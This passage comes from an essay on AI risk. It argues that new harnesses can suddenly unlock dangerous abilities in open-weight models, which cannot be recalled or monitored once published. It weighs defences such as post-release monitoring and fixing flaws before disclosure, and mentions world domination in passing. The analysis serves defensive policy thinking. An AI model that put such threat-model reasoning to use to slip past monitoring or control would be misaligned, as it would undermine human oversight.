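New harnesses can cause this kind of sudden spread because people already have the models. A company can monitor a model on its own servers and cut off customers who misuse it, but nobody can recall published weights. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* puts open models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones and argues that many proposed defences fail because they assume attackers won't have the weights. A comment on the AI Impacts blog describes a related jump that could happen because training a model takes far more computation than running it. The world could go from nobody having an ability to anyone with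 the weights running many copies of a model that has it.

Since testers can't anticipate every harness, Goemans and colleagues recommend watching how people use models after release, involving the cloud companies that run the models, and making society more resilient. They also suggest that testers ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time.

A developer that finds a dangerous technique first can also use its head start for defence. If a new harness finds security flaws, the developer can report them to the software's makers before publishing the method. A four-month lead would probably be too short for world domination, but it could be long enough to fix many of those flaws.
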